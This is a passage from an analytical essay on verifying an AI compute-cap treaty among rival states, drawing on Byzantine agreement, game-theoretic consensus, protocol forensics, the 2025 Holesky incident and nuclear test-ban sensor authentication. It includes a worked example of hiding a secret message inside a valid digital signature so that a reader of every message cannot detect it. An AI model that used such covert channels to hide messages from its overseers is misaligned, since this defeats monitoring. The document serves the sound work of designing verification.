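Strong validity and correct-proposal validity differ if verifiers may also return "inconclusive". Suppose B finds a violation, C finds the evidence inconclusive and A, the liar, votes "no violation". Strong validity permits the verdict "no violation", which no honest state found. Correct-proposal validity forbids it but needs a larger group, because the states can be sure that a verdict has honest support only if f + 1 of them voted for it. Three states that return three different verdicts cannot meet this requirement. Four states can if they have signatures and known deadlines, because with only three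 possible verdicts, at least two of the four must vote the same way. If deadlines hold only eventually, tolerating one liar takes five states, because only four votes are certain to arrive.

Correia and colleagues describe a combination of conditions that avoids the extra members. The protocol must adopt any finding that all honest members share, must never adopt a value that only liars proposed, and may otherwise return "no verdict". The drawback is that when honest members disagree, a liar can sometimes prevent a verdict. Their survey also covers a problem in which each member has its own lists of good and bad decisions, and honest members must never agree on a bad decision. This is closer to the condition B that Lamport and colleagues left undefined, but "bad" still means bad in the members' opinion.

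When deadlines hold only eventually, weakening the condition that a verdict must meet does not let a smaller group succeed. Civit and colleagues prove that if n is at most 3f, every condition a protocol can meet is trivial, meaning that one fixed verdict satisfies it in every case. Three states with one possible liar could meet such a condition by always announcing "no violation" without reading the evidence.

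With more than 3f states, a condition is achievable if, whatever votes arrive, some verdict is acceptable in every situation that could have produced them, and the states can compute that verdict. Suppose that of four states, A and B report a violation, C reports none and D is silent. If D has crashed, the honest states disagree and either verdict is acceptable. But C may be lying while D is merely slow, and D may also have found a violation. All the honest states would then have found one, so strong validity would require "violation". It would require "no violation" only if A and B were both lying, which exceeds the limit of one liar. "Violation" is therefore acceptable in every possible situation.

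Civit and colleagues also show that one method works for every achievable condition. In this method, the states first agree on a list of n − f verdicts and then apply a fixed rule to it. Drafters can therefore argue about the rule without redesigning the protocol.

### A false reading with a valid signature

Suppose the training run in A used 50 gigawatt-hours, which breaks the cap, but A's technicians have fitted a bypass so that the sealed meter measures only 30. The meter signs "30" with its own key, just as it would if the run had really used 30 gigawatt-hours.

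The evidence record, including the signature, is identical in both cases. A verifier without other information therefore has no basis for returning different verdicts, and the validity function allows the same decisions. No protocol can give the right answer in both cases, however many states take part and however secure their signatures are, because the cases differ only in what happened before the data entered the record.

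External validity does not exclude the false record either, because the record is complete and its signatures are genuine. A stricter test might reject implausible readings, but A's technicians can choose a plausible one.

Lamport and colleagues accept this limit for computers. They write that a faulty input device may provide meaningless values, and that a solution to their problem can only guarantee that all processors use the same value. They advise using several input devices, but the processors must still agree on what each device reported. If the states agree on the readings of 2s + 1 meters and take the median, the result lies within the range of the honest readings even if s of the meters give false readings.

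As with participants, the states should count meters by who has access to them. Three meters in a room that A's technicians enter every day count as one. A meter at a substation that another country operates, or B's own satellite measurement of the heat leaving the building, would be a separate source. Neither would reveal a run that A had moved to an undeclared site.

### One program or several

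Even with a sound record, the states must decide whether to run the same verifier. Lamport and colleagues explain that majority voting assumes all working processors produce the same output, which holds as long as they all use the same input. That assumption is reasonable for copies of one program, but not for a treaty in which each state builds its own verifier.

Suppose the three states agree on one deterministic program, which always gives the same output for the same input. They use signed broadcast to fix the evidence record, then each runs the program on it. Each signed verdict includes a short fingerprint of the record and of the program version, so no state can later claim to have used a different record or version. If C signs "no violation" when the program returns "violation", A and B can rerun it and be certain that C's output is wrong, whether C lied or its machine broke.

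The states then hardly need to vote on the verdict, because each can compute it. But any error in the program affects every state at once. A also has a copy of the program, and can test in advance which records the program would clear. The program must also be deterministic, which is not a safe assumption for AI models, because their outputs can vary between runs.

Rivals may prefer to build their own verifiers, partly to keep their methods secret. If B's verifier then finds a violation and C's does not, C may be lying, C's analysts may have misread the data, or B's may have. C sends the same signed "no violation" in all three cases. Two conflicting signatures prove equivocation, but a single false verdict does not show whether its sender erred or lied. C could hand over its program for inspection, but this would also show A how to evade it.

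A mistaken vote from an honest state harms the verdict's accuracy as much as a false vote from a dishonest one, so the voting rule has to allow for both.

### How many votes should a violation need?

Let f be the number of liars, as before, and let e be the largest number of honest states whose verifiers may be wrong about the same case. Suppose that all votes arrive on time and that every honest state holds the same list. Suppose also that the joint verdict is "violation" if at least k states vote for it, and "no violation" otherwise.

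If A kept to the cap, the only votes for a violation come from liars and from honest states that are mistaken. There are at most f + e of these, so the rule never convicts an innocent state if

f + e < k.

If A broke the cap, every state votes for a violation except the liars and the mistaken states. At least n − f − e votes remain, so the rule never misses a violation if

k ≤ n − f − e.

A suitable k exists only if f + e + 1 is at most n − f − e, which gives

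n ≥ 2(f + e) + 1.

If no honest verifier errs, this is the honest-majority condition. Each possible mistake raises the requirement by two states, just as each liar does.

| States | Votes required (k) | Wrong votes that cannot convict an innocent state | Wrong votes that cannot hide a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
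| 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

With three states and k = 2, the rule tolerates one liar or one mistake but not both. In the data-centre case, if a guilty A votes "no violation", a single error by B or C clears A. Requiring all three votes to find a violation protects an innocent state against two wrong votes, but a guilty A can then always clear itself by voting "no violation".

Four states still cannot reliably tolerate one liar and one honest mistake together, but they can choose which kind of error to guard against more strongly. With k = 2, one wrong vote cannot convict and two cannot hide a violation, and with k = 3 these numbers are reversed. Five states with k = 3 are the smallest group that tolerates one liar and one honest mistake, whichever way the mistake goes.

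Honest verifiers may be more likely to make one kind of mistake than the other. Suppose at most a honest verifiers can raise a false alarm and at most b can miss a real violation. The two conditions become f + a < k and k ≤ n − f − b, so n must be at least 2f + a + b + 1. Four states with k = 2 could tolerate one liar and one honest verifier that misses a violation, if no honest verifier raises a false alarm.

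The requirement is higher if messages may be late. The states can then wait for only n − f votes, and the missing votes may be from honest states that found a violation. The votes received may include only n − 2f − e correct ones, which must outnumber up to f + e wrong ones, so n must be at least 3f + 2e + 1. This reduces to 3f + 1 when no honest state makes a mistake. Tolerating one liar and one mistake takes six states, compared with five when messages arrive on time.

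All these results treat e as a firm limit, but verifiers are more likely to have error rates. Suppose each honest verifier is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. If nobody lies, a majority of three is wrong about 2.8% of the time, and a majority of five about 0.9%. If one of the three always votes for the false verdict, the majority is wrong whenever either honest verifier is, which happens 19% of the time, nearly twice the error rate of a single honest verifier. With one such liar among five, the majority is wrong about 5% of the time.

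Whether the verifiers' errors are independent matters more than any of these figures. If a common cause makes all the verifiers fail on the same 10% of cases, the majority also fails on those cases, and adding states does not help.

### Three programs with the same mistake

In February 2025, a shared mistake misled most of the voters, called validators, on Holesky, a public test network for the Ethereum blockchain. Holesky uses a Byzantine fault-tolerant protocol that weights each vote by how much currency the validator has deposited. Each validator relies on a program called an execution client to check whether a proposed block of transactions is valid. Five teams each wrote one of the five execution clients, so Holesky resembled a treaty in which each state builds its own verifier.

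On 24 February, the network switched to new rules, called Pectra, which required the programs to look up validators' deposits at a particular address. According to *Holešky Pectra Incident Post-Mortem* (Beiko and Havel, 2025), three of the five programs, Geth, Nethermind and Besu, had the wrong setting for Holesky. They used the address for Ethereum's main network or, where the setting was missing, a string of zeros. The network split when a deposit arrived in a block that these three accepted and the other two, Erigon and Reth, rejected.

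Most validators ran one of the three. ChainSafe's *Lodestar Holesky Rescue Retrospective* reports that 65% of the eligible stake was voting for the invalid chain by 22:44 UTC, less than an hour after the switch. The figure reached 71%, above the two-thirds needed to mark the chain as "justified", the last step before it becomes final. ChainSafe ran about 6% of the stake, and its validators had also voted for the invalid chain because they all ran Geth.

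The chain failed to become final partly by luck. ChainSafe thinks an unrelated bug that had taken some of its validators offline may have helped. Another team had shut its validators down early as a precaution, and ChainSafe did the same at 23:24.

None of the accounts blames an attacker. The validators that voted for the invalid block were honest as the protocol defines it, and they had applied a test of external validity, but most copies of the test contained the same error. If each program counts as one voter, three of five were wrong. The inequality would require seven voters to tolerate three wrong ones, and a rule requiring three votes out of five would have accepted the block.

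The programs were separate, but their mistake came from the same specification. ETH Daily's *Besu Postmortem On Deposit Addresses*, a summary of the Besu team's report, says the specification gave the address only for the main network. Rival states could make the same kind of error without sharing any code. If a treaty annex omitted the energy use of a new type of chip, B and C might each build a verifier that misjudged every data centre using it, and the two verifiers would then agree on a wrong result.

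The vote also made the mistake harder to correct. Seri-Levi explains in *The Pectra Holesky Incident* that once validators' software detects a justified chain, it ignores blocks that do not descend from it. Corrected programs therefore stayed stuck on the invalid chain until developers added a way to reject the bad block by hand.

Ethereum also destroys part of the stake of validators that sign certain conflicting votes. ChainSafe's validators had already signed for the invalid chain, so moving to the valid one would have exposed them to this penalty. When the developers met on 27 February, only about 10% of the stake backed the valid chain, according to Galaxy's *Ethereum All Core Developers Execution Call #206 Writeup* (2025). They agreed to ask operators to switch off their safeguards against conflicting votes at the same time and accept the penalties. Beiko and Havel report that this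 failed to bring enough validators back, and the network finalized no blocks for two weeks, until 10 March. So many validators then had to leave that the exit queue would have taken about a year and a half to clear, and the developers replaced Holesky with a new test network.

The penalty rule makes sense for validators that sign conflicting votes to split a chain, but it also penalized honest ones that wanted to correct an error. A treaty could avoid some of this harm by punishing a state only for signing two verdicts in the same round, and by giving states a procedure for withdrawing a verdict when they find a mistake in their verifier.

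### Evidence that anyone can check

The minority on Holesky was right, and anyone could confirm this without a vote by comparing the correct address with the setting in each program. According to Seri-Levi, developers traced the problem to the address within an hour. In *Pectra Testnets Incidents Reports*, a collection of the teams' own accounts, the Geth team confirms that its address was missing and lists the fix. Besu's team concludes that programs should stop with an error when a setting is missing instead of using a default.

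Some treaty evidence has the same property. Suppose A's data centre must sign an hourly log of how many chips are running. B obtains a log showing 2,000 chips running at noon on 3 March, and C obtains one for the same building and hour showing 20,000. Both logs carry A's valid signature. Anyone with A's public key and the two logs can confirm the contradiction, including a chip exporter that took no part in the protocol.

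Voting is unnecessary here because a false accusation fails the check. If B invents a second log, it cannot produce A's signature. The condition f + e < k, which protects an innocent state from being outvoted, no longer applies. The states need only one honest member that notices the contradiction and sends both logs to the others. With f liars and e honest states that overlook it, this requires

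n ≥ f + e + 1.

Tolerating one liar and one honest oversight therefore requires three states, compared with five under the voting rule. Tolerating two of each requires five states, compared with nine.

The same reasoning applies when all the states run one deterministic program on one record, since anyone can rerun it and expose a false output. But rerunning the program does not expose an error in the program itself, because every run repeats the error.

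States could also use separately built verifiers to search for evidence and a simple common test to confirm it. B's secret verifier might flag thousands of suspicious hours in the logs, most of them wrongly. Only a pair of contradictory signed logs would count against A, so the false alarms would do no harm, and B would not have to reveal how its verifier chose where to look. Each additional verifier would give the states another chance to find a real contradiction, if it did not share the others' blind spots.

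This kind of proof establishes that A's key signed two incompatible logs, but not that A exceeded the cap. The treaty would therefore have to make contradictory logs a violation in themselves, or at least grounds for an inspection. A faulty clock, or an intelligence service that had stolen the key, could also produce a genuine-looking contradiction, so A would need a chance to explain.

Second, the absence of a contradiction does not show that A complied. Proof of a contradiction may arrive late, or A may have kept its false logs consistent. A finding of "violation" can be final once the states have checked the proof, but a finding of "no violation" should remain open to new evidence.

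Finally, much of the evidence about a data centre does not come in this form. If A's electricity use is higher than its declarations explain, A may say the difference went to cooling, and experts may honestly disagree about whether that is plausible. No common test can settle this, so the states must return to counting votes, and they need enough members to allow for honest mistakes as well as lies.

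## What if a state lies for advantage?

The bounds so far assume that each state is either honest, and always follows the protocol, or faulty, and may do anything. Most governments fit neither description. State A might report its findings faithfully for years and lie only when its own data centre comes under suspicion. State B might lie only when a false accusation would cut off A's chip supply. If the states count everyone who might ever lie for gain as faulty, f equals n and no protocol can help them. Martin (2006), in *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Beyond*, notes that designers can always model selfish behaviour as Byzantine, but cannot build a reliable system if every participant may be Byzantine.

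### Participants that follow their interests

Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005), in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, studied services with many owners and no central authority, such as one in which students back up files on one another's computers. Participants in their BAR model are Byzantine, altruistic or rational. An altruistic participant follows the protocol even when it would gain by departing from it. A rational one departs only when this increases its net benefit, which the designers must be able to calculate. A Byzantine one may do anything, including pursue a benefit the designers did not foresee, such as harm to the others. The model limits only the number of Byzantine participants, and all the rest may be rational.

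The protocol must make following the rules the best choice for each rational participant, provided that the others follow them too. For example, a participant waiting for a message ignores the sender until the message arrives. A rational sender then prefers to send the message, because it could lose the service if it is ignored.

This protocol needs 3f + 2 participants instead of 3f + 1 because the proposer has a conflict of interest. When a participant is slow to put forward its proposal, the others want to move on, but the proposer wants its own proposal to win and may stall. The extra participant lets the others finish without the proposer. A treaty on this model that allowed for one Byzantine state would need five members, so that four could close a case that one member had stalled.

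The model fits a backup service better than a treaty. It assumes that participants value the service too much to risk losing it, but a guilty state A would be glad to see the verification system fail. It also assumes that participants do not care whose request they are serving, or that the protocol can hide this until they have committed themselves, but the protocol cannot hide from A that a case is about A's own data centre. Finally, the model counts colluding participants as Byzantine, so two allies who lie together use up two of the f faults it tolerates.

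### When the others know what a liar wants

Knowing a liar's preferences can reduce the number of honest states needed for agreement. In *Byzantine Agreement with a Rational Adversary*, Groce, Katz and colleagues assume that all messages arrive on time and that a single adversary controls all the liars. The adversary ranks three outcomes: agreement on one verdict, agreement on the other, and a split among the honest participants.

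Suppose C is the liar. It would most like A and B to adopt different verdicts, would accept "violation", and likes "no violation" least. The states broadcast their verdicts and adopt "violation" only if all three vote for it, and "no violation" otherwise. If A and B both find a violation, C could break validity by voting against them, but this would produce the outcome it likes least, so it votes "violation" too. If A and B both find no violation, C's vote changes nothing.

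If the liars' full ranking of outcomes is known, a rule of this kind works for any number of liars below n. The earlier proof that a joint verdict needs an honest majority no longer applies. It requires liars who will vote for either verdict, and these liars would never vote for the one they like least.

The discount shrinks as the states know less:

| What the states know about the liars | Joint verdict possible if |
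|---|---|
| Their full ranking of the three outcomes | f < n |
| They like a split least, but their preferred verdict is unknown | n > 2f |
| They like a split most, but their preferred verdict is unknown | n > 3f, with unsigned messages |

In the middle row, the simple majority vote that failed in the original data-centre case would work for three states. C could still send A and B different verdicts, but it would not want the split this might cause.

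Treaty states are unlikely to know enough about a liar's preferences to get the largest reduction in requirements, since the liar could be A, which wants "no violation", or B, which wants "violation". As in a two-state treaty, any default verdict for disputed cases suits one of them, so it cannot punish both.

If one vote is enough to convict, one false alarm from an honest verifier also convicts. The rule tolerates more liars only because it leaves no room for mistaken votes to convict.

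### Coalitions and the threat of stopping

Allies may gain by lying together even if none would gain by lying alone. Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, call a protocol k-resilient if no member of any coalition of up to k participants can do better when the coalition departs from it. Such a protocol must prevent even a single member from gaining, as when a powerful state threatens or pays its partners to join in. A (k, t)-robust protocol keeps this property even when up to t other participants behave unpredictably.

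This lets messages among the participants replace a trusted go-between. In the table, r is the size of the coalition (k in the paper) and f is the number of unpredictable participants (t in the paper). A "punishment" is a joint action that leaves every coalition member worse off than if it had cooperated.

| What the states can rely on | Condition | f = 1, r = 1 | f = 0, r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
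| Neither cryptography nor a punishment | n > 3f + 3r | 7 | 7 |
| A punishment and known preferences | n > 3f + 2r | 6 | 5 |
| Cryptography and known preferences | n > 2f + 2r | 5 | 5 |
| Cryptography, a punishment and known preferences | n > 2f + r | 4 | 3 |

All four conditions assume reliable deadlines. In the rows with cryptography, a coalition may still gain a negligible amount.

Two states sharing a secret are enough to show how a punishment works. Suppose B and C each hold half of the key to a sealed log. Both want to read the log, but each would prefer to be the only one to read it. They exchange halves over several rounds, but in most rounds the halves are worthless, and neither state can tell whether they are until after the exchange. If either withholds its half, the other stops exchanging for good.

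Suppose each state values reading the log together at 1, reading it alone at 4, and not reading it at 0. If a round is genuine with probability α, withholding is worth at most 4α, so neither state gains by withholding when α is at most 1/4. At α = 1/4, the exchange takes about four rounds on average.

The exchange works because both states want to read the log. If the log incriminated A, and A held one of the halves, A would withhold its half in the first round and be glad the exchange ended.

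The thresholds also assume that participants would tell a trusted go-between the truth. Abraham and colleagues note that this assumption fails for some calculations, in which a participant can lie, mislead everyone else and still work out the right answer. If A is guilty, it has a simpler reason to lie. If it would report "no violation" to a neutral inspector, it will report the same to a protocol that replaces the inspector.

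### A state that prefers no verdict

These discounts assume that a liar does not benefit from deadlock. Groce and colleagues' ranking of outcomes does not include deadlock, and *Rational Consensus* (2020) assumes that every participant would rather accept a decision it dislikes than have none. A state that expects a finding against it would rather have no decision.

A state seeking advantage can withhold its vote. *Towards Rational Consensus in Honest Majority* (Srivastava and Gujar, 2024) studies this when deadlines hold only eventually. It distinguishes rational participants that gain from deadlock, those that gain from the omission of particular items, and those that gain from conflicting decisions. If the Byzantine and rational participants together make up at least a third of the group, and the rational ones gain from deadlock, no protocol can guarantee decisions. Deliberate silence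 looks the same as a crash, so no penalty can target it alone.

With five states, a quorum of four is needed to prevent one liar from creating conflicting records. If two states refuse to vote, only three votes arrive and the system cannot decide. Lowering the quorum to three would restore decisions but let a liar create conflicting records. A state that would either lie or stay silent to avoid a verdict therefore counts against both the safety limit and the liveness limit, so tolerating f such states among n still requires n > 3f.

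Srivastava and Gujar's own protocol needs fewer participants when the rational ones gain only from conflicting decisions and stand to lose a deposit. Before a decision becomes final, the participants show one another the signatures they have collected, which exposes anyone who signed for both sides. Fewer than a quarter of the participants can be Byzantine, and fewer than half can be either Byzantine or rational. Five states could then tolerate one Byzantine state and one rational state, whereas tolerating two liars of any kind takes seven.

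Even if drafters assume that governments never behave erratically, a protocol that handles only crashes does not protect against a state that lies for advantage. According to *Rational Agreement in the Presence of Crash Faults* (2021), leading protocols that tolerate crashes in just under half the group cannot tolerate even one rational participant when message deadlines hold only eventually.

Reliable deadlines would help, because the other states could decide without the silent one, or even count its silence as a vote for a violation. But if silence counts as a vote, anyone who can jam a state's communications can create a vote against that state.

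### Finding the culprits afterwards

If the protocol fails, the states may still be able to prove who broke its rules. *CFT-Forensics* (2023) calls a protocol accountable if, after conflicting decisions, an audit can name at least one participant and prove that every participant it names broke the rules.

With 3f + 1 participants and quorums of 2f + 1, any two quorums share at least f + 1 members. With four states and f = 1, they share at least two. If A, C and D sign "no violation" while B, C and D sign "violation" in the same view, C and D are the culprits because they signed both.

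The proof is harder to find if the decisions come from different views, because PBFT sometimes allows a state to support a new list after a change of leader. Suppose C and D are liars and A's line is slow:

1. In the first view, B, C and D sign "commit" messages for a list that gives "violation", and B decides.
2. C and D call for a new leader and falsely sign that they had prepared nothing. A, which heard nothing in the first view, honestly signs the same.
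3. The new leader, D, uses these three calls to propose a list that gives "no violation". A, C and D commit to it, and A decides.

C and D each signed only one "commit" message per view, but both later denied having prepared anything. B holds the commitments and A holds the denials, so an investigator needs records from both to prove that C and D lied.

Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2020) found in *BFT Protocol Forensics* that small details of a protocol determine whether evidence of lying survives. They compared variants that are equally safe with up to f liars among 3f + 1 participants, and asked what an investigator could prove if up to 2f participants lied and two honest ones reached conflicting decisions.

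| Protocol | Honest participants' records needed | Liars the records can convict |
|---|---|---|
| PBFT, every message signed | 1 | f + 1 |
| HotStuff, variant "view" | 1 | f + 1 |
| HotStuff, variant "hash" | f + 1 | f + 1 |
| HotStuff, variant "null" | 2f | 1 |
| PBFT, some messages with shared-key codes | no number is enough | none |
| Algorand | no number is enough | none |

HotStuff is a later protocol that needs less communication to change the leader, and Algorand is a blockchain protocol whose committee members select themselves. Shared-key codes save computing time, but the sender and receiver hold the same key, so the receiver could have produced the code itself. The receiver can therefore check that a message is genuine but cannot prove it to anyone else.

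For a treaty, preserving evidence matters much more than reducing communication, so the states should sign and keep every message, including calls for a new leader. The Polygraph protocol lets participants that disagree identify the culprits themselves. Sheng and colleagues describe its communication as heavy because it grows with the fourth power of n, the number of participants. That matters for hundreds of computers, but with four participants n⁴ is only 256.

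Smaller groups leave less evidence of who lied. When messages reliably arrive by their deadlines, signatures let 2f + 1 participants reach a joint verdict despite f liars. But Sheng and colleagues prove that in a group this small, an investigator can convict at most one liar, even with every honest participant's records. If five states used such a protocol and three lied to make the other two reach different verdicts, an investigator could prove the guilt of at most one.

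### Ethereum's two rules

Casper, a voting rule designed for the Ethereum blockchain, makes the evidence easier to use. In *Casper the Friendly Finality Gadget* (Buterin and Griffith 2017), validators vote on checkpoints, which are blocks at regular intervals. Each vote links an earlier checkpoint, the source, to a later one, the target. A target becomes "justified" when its source is justified and validators with at least two thirds of all deposits vote for the same link. A justified checkpoint becomes final when a link from it to the next checkpoint also wins a two-thirds vote.

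A validator must not sign two different votes whose targets have the same height, meaning the same position in the sequence. It also must not sign a vote that spans another of its votes, as a vote from height 2 to height 5 spans one from height 3 to height 4.

These rules are enough to identify the culprits. Suppose a checkpoint at height 3 is final, with a link from 3 to 4, and a conflicting checkpoint at the same height or above also becomes final. If the rival chain has a justified checkpoint at height 3 or 4, two groups, each holding two thirds of the deposits, voted for different targets at the same height. Voters holding at least a third of the deposits belong to both groups, and they broke the first rule. Otherwise a link in the rival chain must have jumped over both heights, and voters holding at least a third of the deposits broke the second rule.

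Two of a validator's signed votes are enough to prove it broke the rules, without any records of how leaders changed. A treaty could copy this by requiring each vote to name the last agreed record and the new record it supports. *Combining GHOST and Casper* (2020) reports that a computer proof checker has verified this guarantee.

In the 2017 design, anyone could submit the two votes as proof. The software destroyed the offending validator's deposit, except for a small finder's fee for whoever reported it. A validator that left had to wait about four months to get its deposit back, so that it could not cheat and withdraw it before anyone submitted the proof.

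### Punishing a government

Software cannot confiscate what a government values most. States could place money in escrow, but some country's bank would have to hold it and some authority would have to release it. The deposit would also have to exceed the gain from cheating, and a government that expects a military advantage from a forbidden training run may not put a price on that advantage. Aiyer and colleagues suggest penalties outside the system, such as fines, contractual penalties or disgrace. Their setting has an authority that controls who may join, such as a university that issues identity cards, whereas rival states have no authority above them.

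The punishment would therefore have to come from the other members. With four states, it takes two liars to create conflicting decisions, so the two honest states would have to act against half the members. If they expelled both culprits, the remaining two-member treaty could not tolerate a single liar. They might also depend on one of the culprits for chips or defence. A culprit could claim that someone had stolen its key, unless the treaty held each state responsible for any use of its key.

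Paying one conspirator to betray another may not prevent collusion. Srivastava and Gujar show that a protocol that rewards participants for exposing a plot can fail when the same participants interact repeatedly, as allied governments do. If the plotters agree to end all cooperation after a betrayal, staying loyal may be worth more than the reward.

Proof of a lie can still deter a state that fears exposure. Yamashita and Yasunaga study "timid" adversaries, which attack only if they expect to go undetected, and give a broadcast protocol that takes five rounds even if all but one of the parties are timid. The protocol would not speed up agreement in a small treaty, because ordinary signed broadcast needs fewer rounds when there are only one or two liars. But the result suggests that a state that cares about its reputation would avoid signing contradictory messages.

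If A's power use is hard to interpret, C could sign a false "no violation" verdict and send the same vote to everyone. This is safer than sending conflicting votes because it leaves no contradiction to prove. Aiyer and colleagues address a milder form of this problem, in which a participant may choose between two permitted messages. They ensure that the preferred message takes no more resources to send than the other, so lying saves nothing. That would not deter C, because sending a verdict takes a government few resources and C lies to change the outcome. A long series of votes that always favour C's allies might make the others suspicious, but it would not prove that C lied in any one case.

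Refusing to take part leaves no contradictory signatures either. If B says that A ignored a request for its chip logs, and A says that the request never came, a third state cannot tell who is right. Aiyer and colleagues call this "he said/she said". Their remedy is to send requests through the shared record instead of directly. Every state then sees the request, and if no answer appears in the record by the deadline, a quorum certifies that A did not respond. This would show that A missed the deadline, but not whether it refused or lost its connection.

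Casper has a blunter remedy. If more than a third of validators stop voting, the absent ones gradually lose their deposits until those still voting hold two thirds of the total and can make decisions again. Validators that lost their connection through no fault of their own are penalized too. If a network failure separates two groups, each may drain the other's deposits in its own version of the record, and the two may reach conflicting final decisions without anyone breaking a rule. A treaty that suspended silent members' votes would run the same risk. If a cut cable separated A and B from C and D, each pair could suspend the other and issue its own verdict.

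If state A refuses, certifying its refusal also requires enough votes from the other states. With four states and a quorum of three, the other three must all sign, so one ally of A could block the entry. If there are only three states and all must agree, A could block the record of its own refusal.

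## How have treaties between adversaries handled this?

Rival governments have policed treaties for decades without the protocols described so far. Their engineers used cryptography to stop either side from forging the data, and their negotiators left it to each government or a council vote to judge compliance.

### A sensor on the other side's territory

Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, worked on sensors for verifying a comprehensive ban on nuclear tests. One state, the monitor, would place the sensors on the territory of another, the host, and receive the readings over lines the host controlled. Simmons (1988), in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, assumes that the two states distrust each other and describes both as "presumed deceitful". In the data-centre case, A would be the host and B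 the monitor.

B fears that A, the host, will replace the record of an explosion with one that shows none. A fears that B will invent an explosion, or that the instruments will send B more than the agreed readings, such as intelligence about a nearby base. Ordinary encryption would protect B, but A would have to let messages leave the country without knowing what was in them. The system therefore has to let A read every message but not alter any.

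*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) gives an example in which a sensor adds sixteen zeros to a 48-bit reading and encrypts all 64 bits together. B decrypts the message and accepts it only if it ends in the sixteen zeros. If A alters the encrypted message, it decrypts to an effectively random number, which has a 1 in 65,536 chance of ending that way.

If the same key encrypts and decrypts messages, A cannot have it in advance, because A could then forge readings. B has to hand over each key after the message has gone out, so A must trust B for a short time. Separate keys remove this problem because A can hold the decryption key from the start and read each message before forwarding it, while only the sensor has the key needed to create one.

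### Hidden messages in signatures

Simmons found that a host can miss a hidden message even when it reads everything the sensor sends. Suppose the sensor secretly has two encryption keys, and a message encrypted with either one decrypts to the same reading. The host, A, sees only the agreed reading. B can also tell which key the sensor used, so it learns one extra bit, which might mean that a nearby base is on alert. Simmons called this a subliminal channel.

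Digital signatures can hide much more. In a scheme devised by Taher ElGamal, the signer chooses a new random number for each signature, and Simmons showed that a hidden message can replace that number. The example below uses tiny numbers, but real ones have hundreds of digits. "Mod 23" means the remainder after division by 23.

The numbers 23 and 5 are public. The sensor's secret key is 7, which B also knows, and its public key is 5⁷ mod 23 = 17. The reading is 11, and the hidden message is 3.

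1. The sensor calculates x = 5³ mod 23 = 10, using the hidden message as the exponent.
2. It finds the y for which 7 × 10 + 3y leaves the same remainder as 11 when divided by 22. The answer is 17.
3. It sends the reading, 11, with the signature (10, 17).
4. A checks that 17¹⁰ × 10¹⁷ and 5¹¹ have the same remainder mod 23. Both give 22, so the signature is valid.
5. B, which knows the secret key, looks for the h for which 7 × 10 + 17h leaves the same remainder as 11 when divided by 22. The answer is 3, the hidden message.

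A cannot distinguish this from an honest signature, because the sensor could have chosen 3 at random. The hidden message can be about as long as the open one. Simmons thought the same principle probably applied to digital signature schemes in general. John Pollard broke another of his example schemes in the week after the conference. A treaty meant to last for decades would need a way to replace its signature scheme.

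*Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature* (Desmedt, 1988) proposed letting the host help make the signature. The sensor commits to a random number without revealing it, the host replies with a random number of its own, and the sensor must use the product of the two. The sensor can then no longer choose a number that carries a message, and the host still cannot forge a signature. Desmedt names treaty verification as an application. The sensor can still leak one bit by refusing to finish a signature, but the host would notice. The sensor's owner can also hide a little information in the public key, though only once. Leaks through the timing of the signals need a separate fix.

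### One device from each party

If the sensor contains only B's signing key, B can sign a record of an explosion that never happened. A would know that the record was false but could not prove it to C. Simmons's 1988 solution is a chain of authentication devices, one from each party. A reading counts as genuine only if it passes every device's check, so each party has to trust only its own device.

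| Devices in the sensor | Who can forge a reading |
|---|---|
| B's | B alone |
| A's and B's | A and B together |
| A's, B's and C's | Only all three together |

When all three devices authenticate the data, a forgery would require all three parties to cooperate, leaving no one to deceive. Simmons also claims that no party acting alone can reduce the others' confidence in the data. For example, if A published its own key to cast doubt on an incriminating record, B and C could still rely on their devices. The parties do not have to keep any of the data secret from one another, and an outside arbiter can check that it is authentic.

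With n parties, the chain resists forgery by any n − 1 of them, much as signed broadcast tolerates any number of dishonest parties. The chain only has to establish what the sensor recorded. A joint verdict tolerates fewer dishonest parties because it has to combine conflicting opinions, which requires an honest majority.

Simmons assumes the sensor works and considers only tampering with its data, such as forgery, alteration and replaying old messages. If A muffled a nuclear test by setting it off in a large cavern, the chain would authenticate a misleading reading, like the one from the bypassed meter. Honest analysts can also disagree about an authentic reading. In his arms control article *Witness for the Prosecution*, Ifft recalls that some people during the Cold War were too willing to interpret earthquakes as nuclear explosions.

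The chain also needs every device to work, so any failure stops the supply of authenticated data, and A can cause a failure by cutting the power. Because the devices sit on A's territory, A might also extract the others' keys, as with the sealed counters.

A recent proposal for AI treaties divides trust in a similar way. *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, by nacicankaya, describes how to record a data centre's network traffic when the operator and the inspector distrust each other's equipment. The design combines processors that only one side trusts with optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre without any electronics that the two sides would have to inspect.

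### The test-ban treaty's monitoring network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 extended the problem from two states to well over a hundred. Ifft says that its International Monitoring System will have 337 facilities when complete, with sensors for seismic waves, underwater sound, low-frequency sound in the air and radioactive particles.

While states were still negotiating the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, Draelos's Sandia report *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* recommended public-key signatures for all critical stations. These signatures let every member check a reading but not forge one.

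Members also need to know that they have the right public keys. In *A key management concept for the CTBT International Monitoring System*, Craft proposed a system like those companies use, in which a trusted authority typically vouches for each key. This is more practical than having every state exchange keys with every other, but it makes all members depend on that authority.

The treaty's International Data Centre in Vienna gives monitoring data and analysis to any member that asks. It also provides individual states with free expert analysis if the effort required is reasonable. All members can therefore work from the same signed records, but the centre does not decide whether a state has broken the treaty.

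Ifft distinguishes monitoring, which is gathering data, from verification, which is a political judgement about compliance. In principle each state judges for itself, as the United States has stressed, but Ifft asks how a country such as Bolivia could assess technical claims about activities in Iran. Many smaller states rely on an international body, so there are fewer independent judgements than member states.

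The members may not have the same evidence either. A state can base an inspection request on its own technical information as well as data from the network, but intelligence services will not reveal everything they know or how they learned it. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the United States promised UN inspectors information that would incriminate Iraq. Ifft writes that it failed to provide it, either because it released only part of what it had or because the information did not exist.

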